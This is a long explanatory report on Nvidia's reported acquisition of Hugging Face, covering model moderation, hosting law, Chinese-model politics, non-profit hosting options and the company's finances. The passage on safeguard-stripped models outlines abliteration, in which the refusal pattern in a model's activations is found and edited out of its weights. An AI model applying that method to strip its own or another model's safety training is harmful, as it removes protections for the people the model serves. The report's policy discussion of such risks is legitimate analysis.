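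Critics have so far argued from motive and precedent, since Nvidia does not yet control the hub. Hugging Face measures providers' speed itself, but a hub cannot credibly audit itself. A university group could run most of these tests, and so could AMD, which has an obvious interest in the results. To detect a change, they would need to start recording rankings, routing and support times before the sale closes.

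## The cases for and against stricter policing of hosted models

Whoever runs Hugging Face decides which of its 3 million models stay up, and until 2022 the company had almost no rules for doing so. Its first terms of service, dated May 2021, let it remove any upload it had "a concern" about. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes the episode that pushed the company to write more rules.

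In the summer of 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher took an open language model, GPT-J, and trained it further on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for far-right hate. He let the result, GPT-4chan, post on the board more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it or try it in a browser. Three days later Delangue wrote that he did not support the experiment. He was at first willing to leave the model up if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser demo, but staff eventually blocked all access after failing to find a licence or form of gating that would limit it to research. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

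That objection is still the main argument against strict policing. Supporters of stricter policing reply that a hub can act against harmful models in ways that nobody else can.

### The hub as a place to act

A harmful model can come from any country and run on any suitable computer, but most people will find it on one of a few sites. A hub can delete a file, hide it from search or switch off its demo within minutes. Once people have downloaded copies, neither the developer nor the police can do anything comparable. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still limit the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

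Sexual images of real people made without their consent are the clearest example in the case for stricter policing, because hardly anyone defends them. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that seven of nine leading image-editing models on Hugging Face would undress a person in a photograph on request. Their complaint is mainly about Spaces, the hosted demos where people with no technical skill can do this for free, and not about pornography as such. They do not accuse Hugging Face of making the tools, but the company often supplies the chips that run the demos, which makes it harder to present itself as only a store of other people's files.

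Stricter policing would not need new rules. Hugging Face's content policy already forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, and all sexual content involving minors. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models on the site built to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, with file names that made the purpose plain. If moderators looked for such models, they could remove them without difficult judgements about dual use.

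Hubs that wait for complaints will not find most models made to imitate particular people. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a study of Hugging Face and Civitai, counted almost 35,000 of these models available to download, mostly on Civitai. It found that 96% targeted women and that users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022. That is an average of only about 430 downloads each. Some of the targets were Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, who are unlikely to learn that a stranger has trained a model on their face, and so are unlikely to report it.

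Critics also point to the hub's interest in traffic. Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face's business as a free catalogue that draws people towards paid features, so an upload that earns nothing directly can still help the company. Nvidia's ownership would do little to change this incentive. If Nvidia gains whenever people run models, as supporters of the sale argue, it also gains when they run harmful ones, and only its reputation and the law give it a reason to act against them.

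Models with their safeguards removed are more contentious. The training that makes a language model refuse dangerous requests usually comes late in its development. Hobbyists can undo it by comparing the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, finding the pattern that accompanies refusal, and editing the weights to suppress it. This method, known as abliteration, takes little computing power. Critics see these models as easy to police because publishers often tag them "abliterated" or "uncensored", which lets the hub find them with a search instead of guessing their purpose.

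### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Models are harder to moderate than posts because a model does different things for different people. A moderator can usually read a post in seconds, and the next reader will see the same thing. Gorwa and Veale divide the difficulty of moderating models into what a model contains and what people can do with it.

Models memorise some of their training data, and researchers have shown that GPT-J, the model Kilcher built on, memorised at least 1% of its own. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt makes a model reproduce an illegal image, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of the image. But a hub usually cannot see the training data. A model can also combine innocent material into something harmful, such as fake audio of a real person saying words they never said.

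A hub that judges models as tools has to choose a standard. It could go by what the publisher intended, which it can often infer from the model's name and card. This takes little effort, but publishers can hide their purpose, and some on Civitai used coded labels for the people their models imitated. It could instead wait for evidence of misuse, but most misuse happens on other people's computers. Or it could go by what the model might do, but almost every good image editor would fail that test, since a model that can remove a background for an online shop can probably remove clothes too. Lawyers would recognise these standards as intent, knowledge and strict liability. Hugging Face's list of banned content mixes them, covering content "designed" for some purposes, content "used" for others, and content that "harms others".

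A model's effects show only when someone runs it, and a hub with 3 million models can't run them all. Gorwa and Veale saw little evidence that software could seriously analyze models. That has since changed to some extent, and Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to check the code of popular Spaces for missing filters.

Rough sums suggest that a first round of testing would be affordable. Suppose a hub ran a few prompts on each of its 3 million models, taking an average of ten minutes per model on a chip that costs $2 an hour. That would take 500,000 hours and cost $1 million, less than 1% of Hugging Face's estimated yearly revenue. Suppose also that one model in 200 breaks the rules, and that the test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 13,500 models that break the rules and 59,700 that don't. If staff spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, they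 would need about 18,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people.

A hub could pay for that, but it could not safely skip the human check, because four in five of the flagged models would be flagged wrongly. The estimate also depends on having a short test. One exists for nudity, because software can recognise a naked body in an image. It is far harder to write a few prompts that show whether a language model would give real help to someone planning an attack.

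### Uses, copies and censorship

Opponents of strict policing argue that the same ability serves good and bad ends. A language model that refuses to write attack code is less useful to a security team testing its own systems. According to Delangue, Hugging Face's defence against OpenAI's agents depended on open models. Novelists, and researchers who study hate speech, also have lawful reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Anyone who has the original model can repeat the edit that removes its safeguards, so deleting the edited copies achieves little while the original remains available.

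Copies also survive removal. In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, withdrew it after an outcry, and GitHub removed versions that others had uploaded. Gorwa and Veale still found several imitations on GitHub in autumn 2023. When Civitai tightened its rules that year, one user said he had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model he had liked. Civitai later added a private store called Vault, which keeps a user's copy of a model after the site deletes it. A new hub, Shoggoth, used peer-to-peer technology so that nobody could remove anything. Strict rules at the main hub could therefore push some users towards places without any.

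How much this weakens the case for removal depends on how many people would look elsewhere. Evidence from a closed service suggests that convenience matters a great deal. Deepfake tools had been around for years when X built image editing into its main interface in late 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, then produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images within days, according to Applied Social Media Lab (2026), a Harvard group. The episode also shows that the problem is not confined to open models. If a failed search had stopped even a tenth of those 15 million downloads, removal would have prevented 1.5 million of them.

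Switching off a demo also does little harm to legitimate users, because they can still download the model. The case for policing is therefore strongest for Spaces and for models of named people, and weakest for general models that someone might misuse.

The fear of censorship is harder to measure but has a basis in Hugging Face's record. After takedown requests, the company removed models that made a synthetic voice of China's president, Xi Jinping, sing. It relied on the loosely written licence of the software behind them. When the company blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, it left the model's page and public debate up. In the Xi case it deleted the discussion pages along with the models, so outsiders could no longer see how it had reached its decision. Gorwa and Veale regard the licence as a pretext for a political decision, and they doubt that a hub should enforce whatever terms a publisher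 writes.

The content policy also forbids anything that breaks "any applicable law or regulation", apparently in any country. Read literally, this rule would let the strictest government decide what people in every other country may download. A large owner such as Nvidia might be more exposed to such pressure than a start-up, since it does business with many governments and has more to lose by offending them.

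Gorwa and Veale's main practical proposal is an "evidence pack", a standard form that lists what a complainant should supply to show that a model is harmful or misused. They also want appeals and some outside oversight. The form would help a hub deal with rights holders and researchers. It would do less for a woman who doesn't know that a model of her exists, so the hub would still have to search for such models itself.

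### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026 Huang used his first post on X to publish a letter that has become the industry's standard defence of open models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* counted 25 signers at first, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 signers by 2 August, including OpenAI. The list published with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) now also includes Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

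The signers argue that open models let small organisations build on advanced AI without training their own, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and let many outsiders find and fix weaknesses. They warn that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but they oppose a ban, arguing that attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of similar ability. They ask for protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms".

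The signers aimed their letter at the US government. Four days earlier, news had broken that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The letter doesn't mention China or discuss hubs, and a company could sign it and still remove models from its own site. The signers' standard may even support some removals. Bouchaud and Semenzin's test demos never produced an image, but users kept asking the demos to undress the person in a photograph, which is fairly direct evidence of attempted abuse. The standard gives much less support for removing a general language model on the grounds that it might one day help an attacker.

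Many signers also sell chips, cloud services or software that customers use with open models. This financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it makes the number of signers weak evidence for them.

### What the law requires of a host

Few laws mention model hubs. The main rules that apply to them come from laws on online platforms, intimate images and AI developers.

| Where | Rule | Who has the duty | Position in early December 2026 |
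|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Digital Services Act: act on specific notices of illegal content | Hosts | Applies to all hosts since February 2024 |
| EU | AI Act: ban on tools that make intimate images without consent | Developers and users of the tools | Due to start on 2 December 2026, provided the Council of the EU adopted it first |
| EU | AI Act: documentation for general-purpose models | Developers, with lighter duties for open licences | Applies since August 2025 |
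| UK | Online Safety Act: assess the risk of illegal content and remove it | Hosts of user content | Applies since March 2025 |
| US | Take It Down Act: remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Sites that host user content | Applies since May 2026 |

Under the Digital Services Act, a host becomes liable for illegal content if it knows of it and fails to act quickly. A notice establishes that knowledge if it is precise enough for a "diligent economic operator" to see the problem without a detailed legal study. Gorwa and Veale think this test suits models badly, because it may take an experiment to prove what a model can do. The Act's heaviest duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. If Hugging Face reached Delangue's target of 100 million users, nearly half would have to be in the EU to meet that threshold, although regulators also count visitors without accounts.

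The European Parliament approved a ban on so-called nudifiers on 16 June 2026. It covers systems designed to make intimate images without consent and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against doing so. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, relays the objection that a ban on apps will miss tools further up the supply chain on a hub. A Space looks much more like a banned system than a bare weight file does, because it takes a photograph and returns an image. The duty to comply would probably fall on the Space's author, who may be an anonymous hobbyist outside Europe. Regulators could still act through the hub, because EU market surveillance rules allow them to order takedowns and require intermediaries to cooperate.

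The AI Act otherwise deals with open-weight models through their developers. Developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open licence can skip some of the required documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The hub is neither developer nor user. Gorwa and Veale think it might count as a distributor, but this would conflict with EU law's protections for hosts.

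British law goes furthest in treating a tool as content. The Protection of Children Act covers data "capable of conversion into" an indecent image of a child, including a computer-made one, and Gorwa and Veale think a generative model would qualify under some conditions. A hub that knowingly kept such a model up would then face criminal law and not just a takedown notice. For adults, the offence of sharing an intimate image covers one that only "appears" to show the victim, but it is unclear whether it could cover a model able to produce such an image. The UK is also moving to ban nudifier apps, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

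American hosts have the most freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Act shields them from liability for most of what users upload, though not from federal criminal law or copyright claims. The Take It Down Act requires sites to remove an image within two days of a victim's report, but not to remove the model that made it. Victims must also find the images and report them through systems that the Applied Social Media Lab calls opaque, inconsistent and burdensome.

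### Pressure over Chinese models

Governments also worry about where models come from. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which ranks among the most capable models. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Fortune (2026) also cited an Axios report that the White House had considered requiring US companies that use Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

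Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that the United States had not imposed a general ban on these models by mid-October. Two proposals in Congress would restrict government use. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The section would also cover models that others have substantially derived from those models by further training, merging or quantisation.

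Neither proposal would require a hub to delete anything, but the second would give every defence supplier a legal reason to check which models a model was built from. The obvious place to check is the parent-model label on Hugging Face, which publishers can leave blank. Suppliers would therefore want the hub to verify the label, and that would be a large new policing job.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that, under export law, it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam writes that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. A hub that received a similar order for a set of weights would have the same problem, and gating that asks only for a name and an email address would not solve it.

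Nvidia told investors in August that US rules could limit its support for Chinese models, according to OECD's *Nvidia Expands Support for Chinese AI Models Amid U.S. Regulatory Risks* (2026). Its September filing on its purchase of Hugging Face warned that restrictions on models from China could materially harm Hugging Face's business, as Fox Business' *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B* reported. The warning is partly routine, since companies list many risks that never occur. If Hugging Face had to drop its Chinese models, users could still get them from ModelScope.

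Chinese export rules could also shrink the supply. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed requiring export licences for the weights of the country's most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on any of several measures. No released Chinese model has reached the training threshold and only four have reached the parameter threshold, but the ranking criterion could cover many more. Developers must already register certain transfers abroad, and it is unclear whether publishing weights counts as one.

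The public consultation on China's proposed AI export controls ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The draft exempts weights that are already public, which gives Chinese laboratories a reason to release their largest models before the rules become final. Once the rules are final, a hub outside China could keep the models it already has but might not receive their successors.

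## The case for non-profit, public or shared hosting

Most critics who expect Nvidia to tilt Hugging Face in its own favor want to monitor or restrain the new owner. Others argue that a library that a whole field depends on should not belong to one of the firms it serves, however well that firm behaves.

The argument holds even if commercial hosts act in good faith. A foundation or a university has no chips to sell, so it would gain nothing by steering users towards a particular vendor's. Users would still have to check that it ran the hub competently, but they would have much less reason to suspect that its default settings favoured one vendor.

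Days after the announcement, a Hugging Face user posting as NitrAI wrote in *My (really ugly) thoughts on NVIDIA acquiring Hugging Face* that the site had always appealed to people as a neutral place to test a model on any chip. A commentator in Entrepreneur India's *Closed vs Open* said the library had succeeded "precisely because it belonged to no camp", and credited the 2023 funding round for this. Splitting the shares among rivals was a private form of shared ownership, but it could not stop the shareholders from selling to one of them.

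Some Europeans also care which country's law applies to the hub. The sale changes little in that respect. Hugging Face moved its headquarters to the United States in 2017, according to Alliancy's *L'open source peut-il rester souverain sous la coupe de Nvidia ?* (2026), so it was already subject to American law.

### Who has proposed what

The fullest proposals predate the sale and concern public AI in general more than hubs. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that governments, universities, public utilities and non-profits must "provision, host, and maintain" models. Several of them work for organisations that could benefit from such spending, including the Public AI Network and the non-profit research group LAION.

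One of their footnotes describes an imaginary library that is a good analogy for a model hub. Its books are free to all, but its catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide to find anything. The books remain a public good, while the guide can charge a fee. On a hub with 3 million models, the search page and default settings act as the guide, and free licences on the models do not make that guidance impartial.

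Tan and colleagues also answer the objection that Hugging Face and similar companies already host open models well. They argue that companies can withdraw such services or change the terms, and cite Alibaba's decision in April 2026 to end the free version of its coding tool, Qwen Code. Yet they want public money to underwrite the existing system rather than replace it. That advice was easier to follow when Hugging Face was independent. After the sale, a government that underwrote the hub would be subsidising one of the world's richest companies.

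*European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, comes closer to proposing a public host. The European Union plans up to five "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, and a €20 billion fund would cover about a third of their construction. Tarkowski and Sieker want these sites to offer permanent storage for open datasets and models, and public services for running them. They call infrastructure public only if the public oversees it, pays for it or operates it, and they suggest that governments might take majority stakes in successful projects. A half stake in Hugging Face would cost about $6.5 billion at Nvidia's price.

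*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) argues that people who run models on their own machines depend less on the big clouds, but then depend on whoever controls the hub they download from. Of the submissions it examines from a US government consultation on open models, only Mozilla's counted governance and infrastructure as part of openness. The paper's own remedy would not change who owns the hub, but would require publishers of large models to supply tested code for at least one platform other than Nvidia's. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which open weights become a commons only when a community also governs the data, computing, documentation and energy behind them.

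Hugging Face itself has asked for public money for open-source AI. In November 2025 it joined Mozilla, Mistral and dozens of other organisations in a letter to European leaders, which the Open Source Initiative's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) reproduces. The signers asked for public purchasing, development funds, computing time, data and training. They did not ask for a public model hub, perhaps because most of them were largely satisfied with Hugging Face's.

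### Four ways to own a hub

The main alternatives to ownership by a company differ in who can sell the hub, who sets its rules and who can cut off its funding.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who decides | Who pays | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member-funded foundation | The foundation, which has no shareholders | A board that members elect, and its staff | Members, donors and perhaps heavy users | Members stop paying, or the largest one dominates |
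| Public or research host | A government agency, university or international body | Officials or scientists with a public mandate | Taxpayers | A new government cuts the budget or dictates content |
| Company with a charter or golden share | Ordinary shareholders, plus the holder of one special share | Managers, subject to a veto on listed matters | Customers and the parent company | The owner neglects things the veto does not cover |
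| Federation | Each host owns its own servers | The hosts jointly, or whoever runs the shared index | Each host pays for what it stores | Hosts drop unpopular files, or the index operator takes control |

A foundation has no shares, but its board can still sell its assets. In 2019 the non-profit Internet Society agreed to sell the registry that manages .org web addresses to the investment firm Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. ICANN, which oversees internet names, blocked the sale in 2020 by refusing its consent. Anyone founding a non-profit hub would therefore want a rule against such a sale and an outside body able to enforce it.

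A public host needs a legal body that can sign contracts and hire staff across borders. Europe recently created one that might be suitable. Sovereign Tech Agency's *Regain digital power* (2025) announced the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy with its own governance and legal personality. According to the European Commission, it will be based in Paris, pool its members' resources and admit other EU countries at any time. It covers shared data infrastructure and public administration. A model hub could plausibly count as data infrastructure, but the four governments would have to agree on that and pay for it.

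A golden share leaves a company in private hands but gives one holder a veto over certain decisions. In 2025 the US government took one in US Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. A foundation could hold a similar share in Hugging Face and use it to block decisions such as changing the routing rule or removing support for AMD's chips. A competition authority might demand something like this as a condition of the sale. But the veto would not help if Nvidia's engineers took a month longer to support each new model on AMD's chips, because there would be no decision to block.

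A charter that commits managers to a public purpose is even weaker when funders and staff oppose enforcing it. OpenAI's non-profit board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. It reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

In a federation, many hosts store the files and share one index. The index lists each model's name, the hosts that hold it and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A user's program looks up the model, downloads it from any listed host and recalculates the checksum. If even one byte has changed, the codes won't match and the program rejects the file, so users need to trust the index but not every host. Debian's volunteers have distributed their free operating system in much this way for decades, through servers lent by universities and companies.

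Hugging Face's software could work with such a system, because users can change the address it fetches models from. But as noze points out, a plain copy of the weights would leave out model cards and the compressed versions that other people publish separately, so the index would have to cover those too. Gating would be weakened most, because a publisher who wants to approve each download needs every host to enforce the rule, and one careless host could defeat it.

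### What comparable repositories live on

Non-profits and public bodies already run several large libraries of digital files. The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the most similar to a model hub among those in daily use. Programmers use it to download add-on code for the Python language. The Python Software Foundation, an American non-profit, runs PyPI, and the company Fastly donates the network that delivers the files. In October 2025 the foundation said it had a yearly budget of about $5 million and a staff of 14. The budget also covers work unrelated to PyPI.

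arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, spent more than two decades at Cornell University with support from member libraries and charitable grants. In 2023 the Simons Foundation and the US National Science Foundation together committed more than $10 million to it. Scientific papers are small files, so that money went much further than it would on model weights.

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, runs Zenodo, a free repository for research data and software that began in 2013 with EU support. Zenodo is a small addition for CERN, which spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year and already stores enormous amounts of physics data. Zenodo is the best precedent for a research host, but it caps each upload at 50 gigabytes by default, so the 60-gigabyte Swahili model from the first section would need special permission.

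Software Heritage, which the French research institute Inria started in 2016, collects the world's public source code with backing from UNESCO and corporate sponsors. The Internet Archive in San Francisco, which preserves web pages, books and recordings, is larger and spends tens of millions of dollars a year. It relies on donations, grants and the fees libraries pay it to archive websites. Both exist mainly to preserve material, and neither has to deliver the same huge file to a million users in a month.

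The organisations that run package registries such as PyPI, which distribute code libraries, say their finances are shaky. On 23 September 2025, eight of them and their backers published a joint letter, Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025). They wrote that a few organisations pay most of the cost while most large commercial users pay nothing, and that demand grows exponentially while sponsorship grows linearly at best. They also objected that companies use the registries as a free way to distribute proprietary products. The signers included commercial and non-profit operators, so non-profit status alone neither causes nor solves the problem.

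OpenSSF's 2026 update, *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II*, projected that the registries would serve more than 10 trillion downloads that year and put their costs at "millions of dollars per year". PyPI was gaining nearly 900 new packages a day, about two and a half times the 2025 rate, and AI coding tools were adding to the load.

The registries propose to keep access free for individuals and charge heavy commercial users for speed, reliability or usage statistics. Such fees could raise a lot of money from very few users. Sonatype's *From Abuse to Alignment* reports that 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the use of Maven Central, the Java registry that the company runs.

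### What a foundation would have to raise

Package registries are a poor guide to the cost of a model hub, because packages are much smaller than models. If all the registries spent a total of $10 million a year on 10 trillion downloads, each download would cost a ten-thousandth of a cent. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. At $5 per terabyte, sending it once costs 8 cents, the same as 80,000 package downloads.

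The estimate below assumes that price for delivery, which a very large customer might negotiate. It also assumes $20 per terabyte a month for storage, close to the big clouds' list prices, and $200,000 a year for each employee. Both hubs keep two copies of every file.

The curated hub holds 10,000 models averaging 30 gigabytes, sends out 50 petabytes a month (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) and employs 25 people. The full hub holds the 3 million models and 500,000 datasets that Huang counted, which fill 50 petabytes if models average 10 gigabytes and datasets 40. It sends out 500 petabytes a month and employs 250 people.

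| Yearly cost | Curated hub | Full hub |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | $0.14 million | $24 million |
| Delivery | $3 million | $30 million |
| Staff | $5 million | $50 million |
| Total | $8.1 million | $104 million |

A foundation could run the curated hub with 81 members paying $100,000 each. The total is more than the Python Software Foundation's entire budget, but the industry could easily afford it, having raised hundreds of millions of dollars for Hugging Face alone. The full hub would cost about $104 million a year, roughly twenty times the Python Software Foundation's budget. If one in 200 of the companies that use Hugging Face joined, the hub would have 1,000 members, each owing $104,000 a year. The registries' experience suggests that most companies would rather let others pay.

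The total depends heavily on the price of delivery. At $20 per terabyte, the curated hub would cost $17 million and the full one $194 million. Even the lower figure for the full hub is only about half the $200 million assumed earlier for Hugging Face's yearly costs, partly because it leaves out the free chips behind the company's demos. These estimates are consistent with Delangue's statement in Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) that his business did not require "burning tons of money like the model builders".

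Traffic would also be very uneven. Tan and colleagues report 6 million monthly downloads for the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 170,000 for OLMo 3-7B, a comparable model from a non-profit laboratory. If every counted download transferred the full file, Llama downloads alone would total 96 petabytes a month, nearly twice the traffic allowed for the whole curated hub. Real traffic is much lower because the counter includes reloads. If one count in ten were a real transfer, Llama would cost about $580,000 a year to deliver and OLMo about $14,000. A foundation would therefore spend most of its delivery budget on the products of large companies, much as the package registries do. It could reasonably ask those companies for the largest contributions, but it would also have good reason to worry about the influence that came with them.

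A foundation could instead charge for large downloads. Tan and colleagues mention the light dues that shipowners paid towards lighthouses. A ship could hardly avoid these dues if it wanted to enter the port, but a company that disliked a hub's charges could download the same weights elsewhere. Fees would therefore work best if they bought something that a plain copy lacks, such as guaranteed speed or a record of which versions had passed a security check.

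### Dependence, delay and political control

Some defenders of the sale think none of this is necessary. The commentator in Entrepreneur India who praised the hub's independence also argued that others can cheaply copy and rebuild an open library, so an owner who plays favourites will lose the community. The table partly supports him, since storing everything might cost $24 million a year, a trivial sum for Google or Amazon. But Nvidia is paying about 124 times the full hub's annual running costs, a price that makes sense only if the users and their habits are harder to copy than the files.

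Donations can create dependence too. According to OpenSSF, registries run mainly on donated infrastructure and credits, along with small paid teams and volunteers. A model hub's most likely donors would be cloud companies, several of which sell chips or models of their own. Even organisations that set out to be public rely on commercial ones. Public AI, a non-profit that runs publicly developed models on donated computing, joined Hugging Face as an inference provider in September 2025, according to its *Latest updates and insights*.

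A donor still has less power than an owner, because it can leave but cannot change the search rankings. The foundation can reduce the risk from a donor leaving by spreading its support across several companies. If one company donated all the curated hub's delivery and then withdrew, the foundation would have to replace 37% of its budget. If five companies shared the delivery equally and one withdrew, it would have to replace about 7%.

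The criticism that committees are slow has some merit. Tan and colleagues concede that European governments split their resources among so many national language models that no project had enough computing power for a leading one, but they cite CERN and W3C, which sets standards for the web, as examples of good public institutions. Storing files is also more routine than training a leading model. Notable open-weight models came out about every two days last summer, so a board that voted on each one would soon fall behind. PyPI avoids this by letting publishers upload under general rules that its staff enforce. A foundation would probably be slower than a company to invent something like Spaces, and users who value new features might reasonably prefer the company.

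Public money can come with political conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its bid for a $1.5 million US government security grant. The terms would have barred it from running any programme that promoted diversity, including programmes the grant did not fund, and the government could have demanded the money back if the foundation broke them. The grant was tempting because it was worth nearly a third of the foundation's yearly budget, but the withdrawal shows that a non-profit with other income can refuse such money.

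A government that owned the hub could influence it directly, without relying on grants. If Congress barred federal agencies from using Chinese models, as one pending bill would, a federal hub could hardly keep distributing models such as Qwen. A consortium of several countries is safer because no single government can give it orders, but its members could still agree on a ban. Commercial owners also face government pressure, so private ownership is not clearly better on this point.

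Non-profit hubs would also have to police what they host. OpenSSF's list of a registry's jobs includes blocking or removing malicious packages, preventing impostors from using well-known names and handling legal questions. In 2025 arXiv, which relies heavily on volunteer moderators, stopped accepting most computer-science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already reviewed them, after AI tools helped flood it with submissions. The Internet Archive withdrew about 500,000 books from its lending library after publishers sued it for copyright infringement and won. One such lawsuit could ruin a small foundation, whereas Nvidia could easily afford the legal fees.

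A curated hub is much easier to police. On the assumptions used earlier for screening all of Hugging Face, testing 10,000 models would cost about $3,300, and checking the flagged ones would take staff about 60 hours. But the hub would accept only one in 300 of the models now on Hugging Face. Those would certainly include Qwen and Llama, which several companies would gladly host anyway. The Swahili laboratory would probably have to stay on the commercial hub, as would most small publishers, who have the least power to object if its owner changes the rules.

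## Whether a free hub can pay for itself

A foundation would struggle to collect money from people who can already use the hub for free, and Hugging Face has the same problem. Its answer is a freemium business, in which basic use is free and a minority of users buy extras. In February 2026 Jeff Boudier, the company's head of monetisation, told Observer that 3% to 5% of users paid, which means each paying user supports 19 to 32 others. The customers he named include OpenAI and Anthropic, so companies that sell closed models help pay for the main library of open ones.

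### What the paying users buy

According to Hugging Face's *Billing*, the company earns its money by "providing advanced features and simple access to compute for AI". It sells the features by subscription. Individuals can buy PRO, which costs $9 a month according to Hugging Face's *Subscribe to Pro* and includes eight times the free allowance on the shared demo chips. Companies pay per employee for features such as single sign-on and a choice of where their data is stored. On Amazon's AWS Marketplace, Hugging Face lists this plan as Enterprise Hub, at $20 a seat. MetaCTO, a software consultancy, gives the same price for what is now the Team plan and $50 or more for Enterprise.

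Hugging Face rents compute to customers by the hour. An Inference Endpoint is a machine reserved for running one customer's model, and the company's *Pricing* page lists rates from 3.3 cents an hour for a small processor to $80 an hour for eight Nvidia H100 chips. Jobs are for one-off tasks such as a training run, and their *Pricing and Billing* page lists rates starting at one cent an hour.

| Product | Price |
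|---|---|
| PRO, for individuals | $9 a month |
| Team | $20 per user a month |
| Enterprise | From $50 per user a month |
| Extra private storage | $18 per terabyte a month, falling to $12 above 500 terabytes |
| Extra public storage | $12 per terabyte a month, falling to $8 above 500 terabytes |
| Inference Endpoints | $0.033 to $80 an hour |
| Jobs | $0.01 to $40 an hour |
| Requests routed to inference providers | The provider's own price |
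| Reachy Mini, a desktop robot | From $299 |

Some of these revenue lines bring in less than they seem to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply the machines behind Inference Endpoints, so they receive part of what customers pay for the service. Routing requests to inference providers earns Hugging Face nothing directly and costs it a little, because it gives every free account ten cents of credit a month and every PRO subscriber $2, according to its *Pricing and Billing* page. If all 18 million users spent their ten cents every month, the company would owe providers $21.6 million a year, though most people probably never use the credit.

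Hugging Face has sold robots since it bought the French firm Pollen Robotics in 2025. Delangue told Observer that the company had shipped nearly 10,000 Reachy Minis. At the starting price, those sales would total about $3 million, before subtracting the cost of parts.

### Revenue in 2026

Hugging Face is a private company, so its revenue figures come from interviews, press reports and outside estimates. *Hugging Face*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $53 million at the end of 2024 and $81 million at the end of 2025. In February, Boudier said the company made a profit in some quarters and invested in others, and still had money from its 2023 funding round. Sacra puts the run rate at $100 million in June. If the lower end of Boudier's range still held then, 97% of users were paying nothing.

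The August figure of $150 million comes from The Information (2026), a technology news site, which reported on 24 August that annualised revenue had jumped 50%. Other outlets repeated it, including The Indian Express, which was relaying Reuters. The remark about profit comes from Delangue, who said on TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast that the company was close to profitability and had only recently begun to spend the money it raised in 2023, according to Inc. Russia, a business magazine. Nolan (2026) put the two claims into one sentence in *Nvidia agrees to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, reports*, and they have appeared together since.

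A run rate of $150 million means Hugging Face took in about $12.5 million in its latest month. If revenue rose steadily between the dates of Sacra's figures, the company took in about $90 million over the twelve months to August. Nvidia's price was 86 times the run rate but more than 140 times the twelve-month revenue.

Hugging Face's subscriber count doubled in the first half of 2026, and most of its revenue comes from compute and storage, according to a report by The Information relayed by Inc. Russia. Doubling in six months means growing about 12% a month, whereas revenue that rises by half in two months is growing 22% a month. Compute probably accounts for much of the difference. Customers can stop buying compute at any time, and Hugging Face has to pay for the machines, so an extra dollar of compute revenue contributes less to funding the free hub than an extra dollar of subscriptions.

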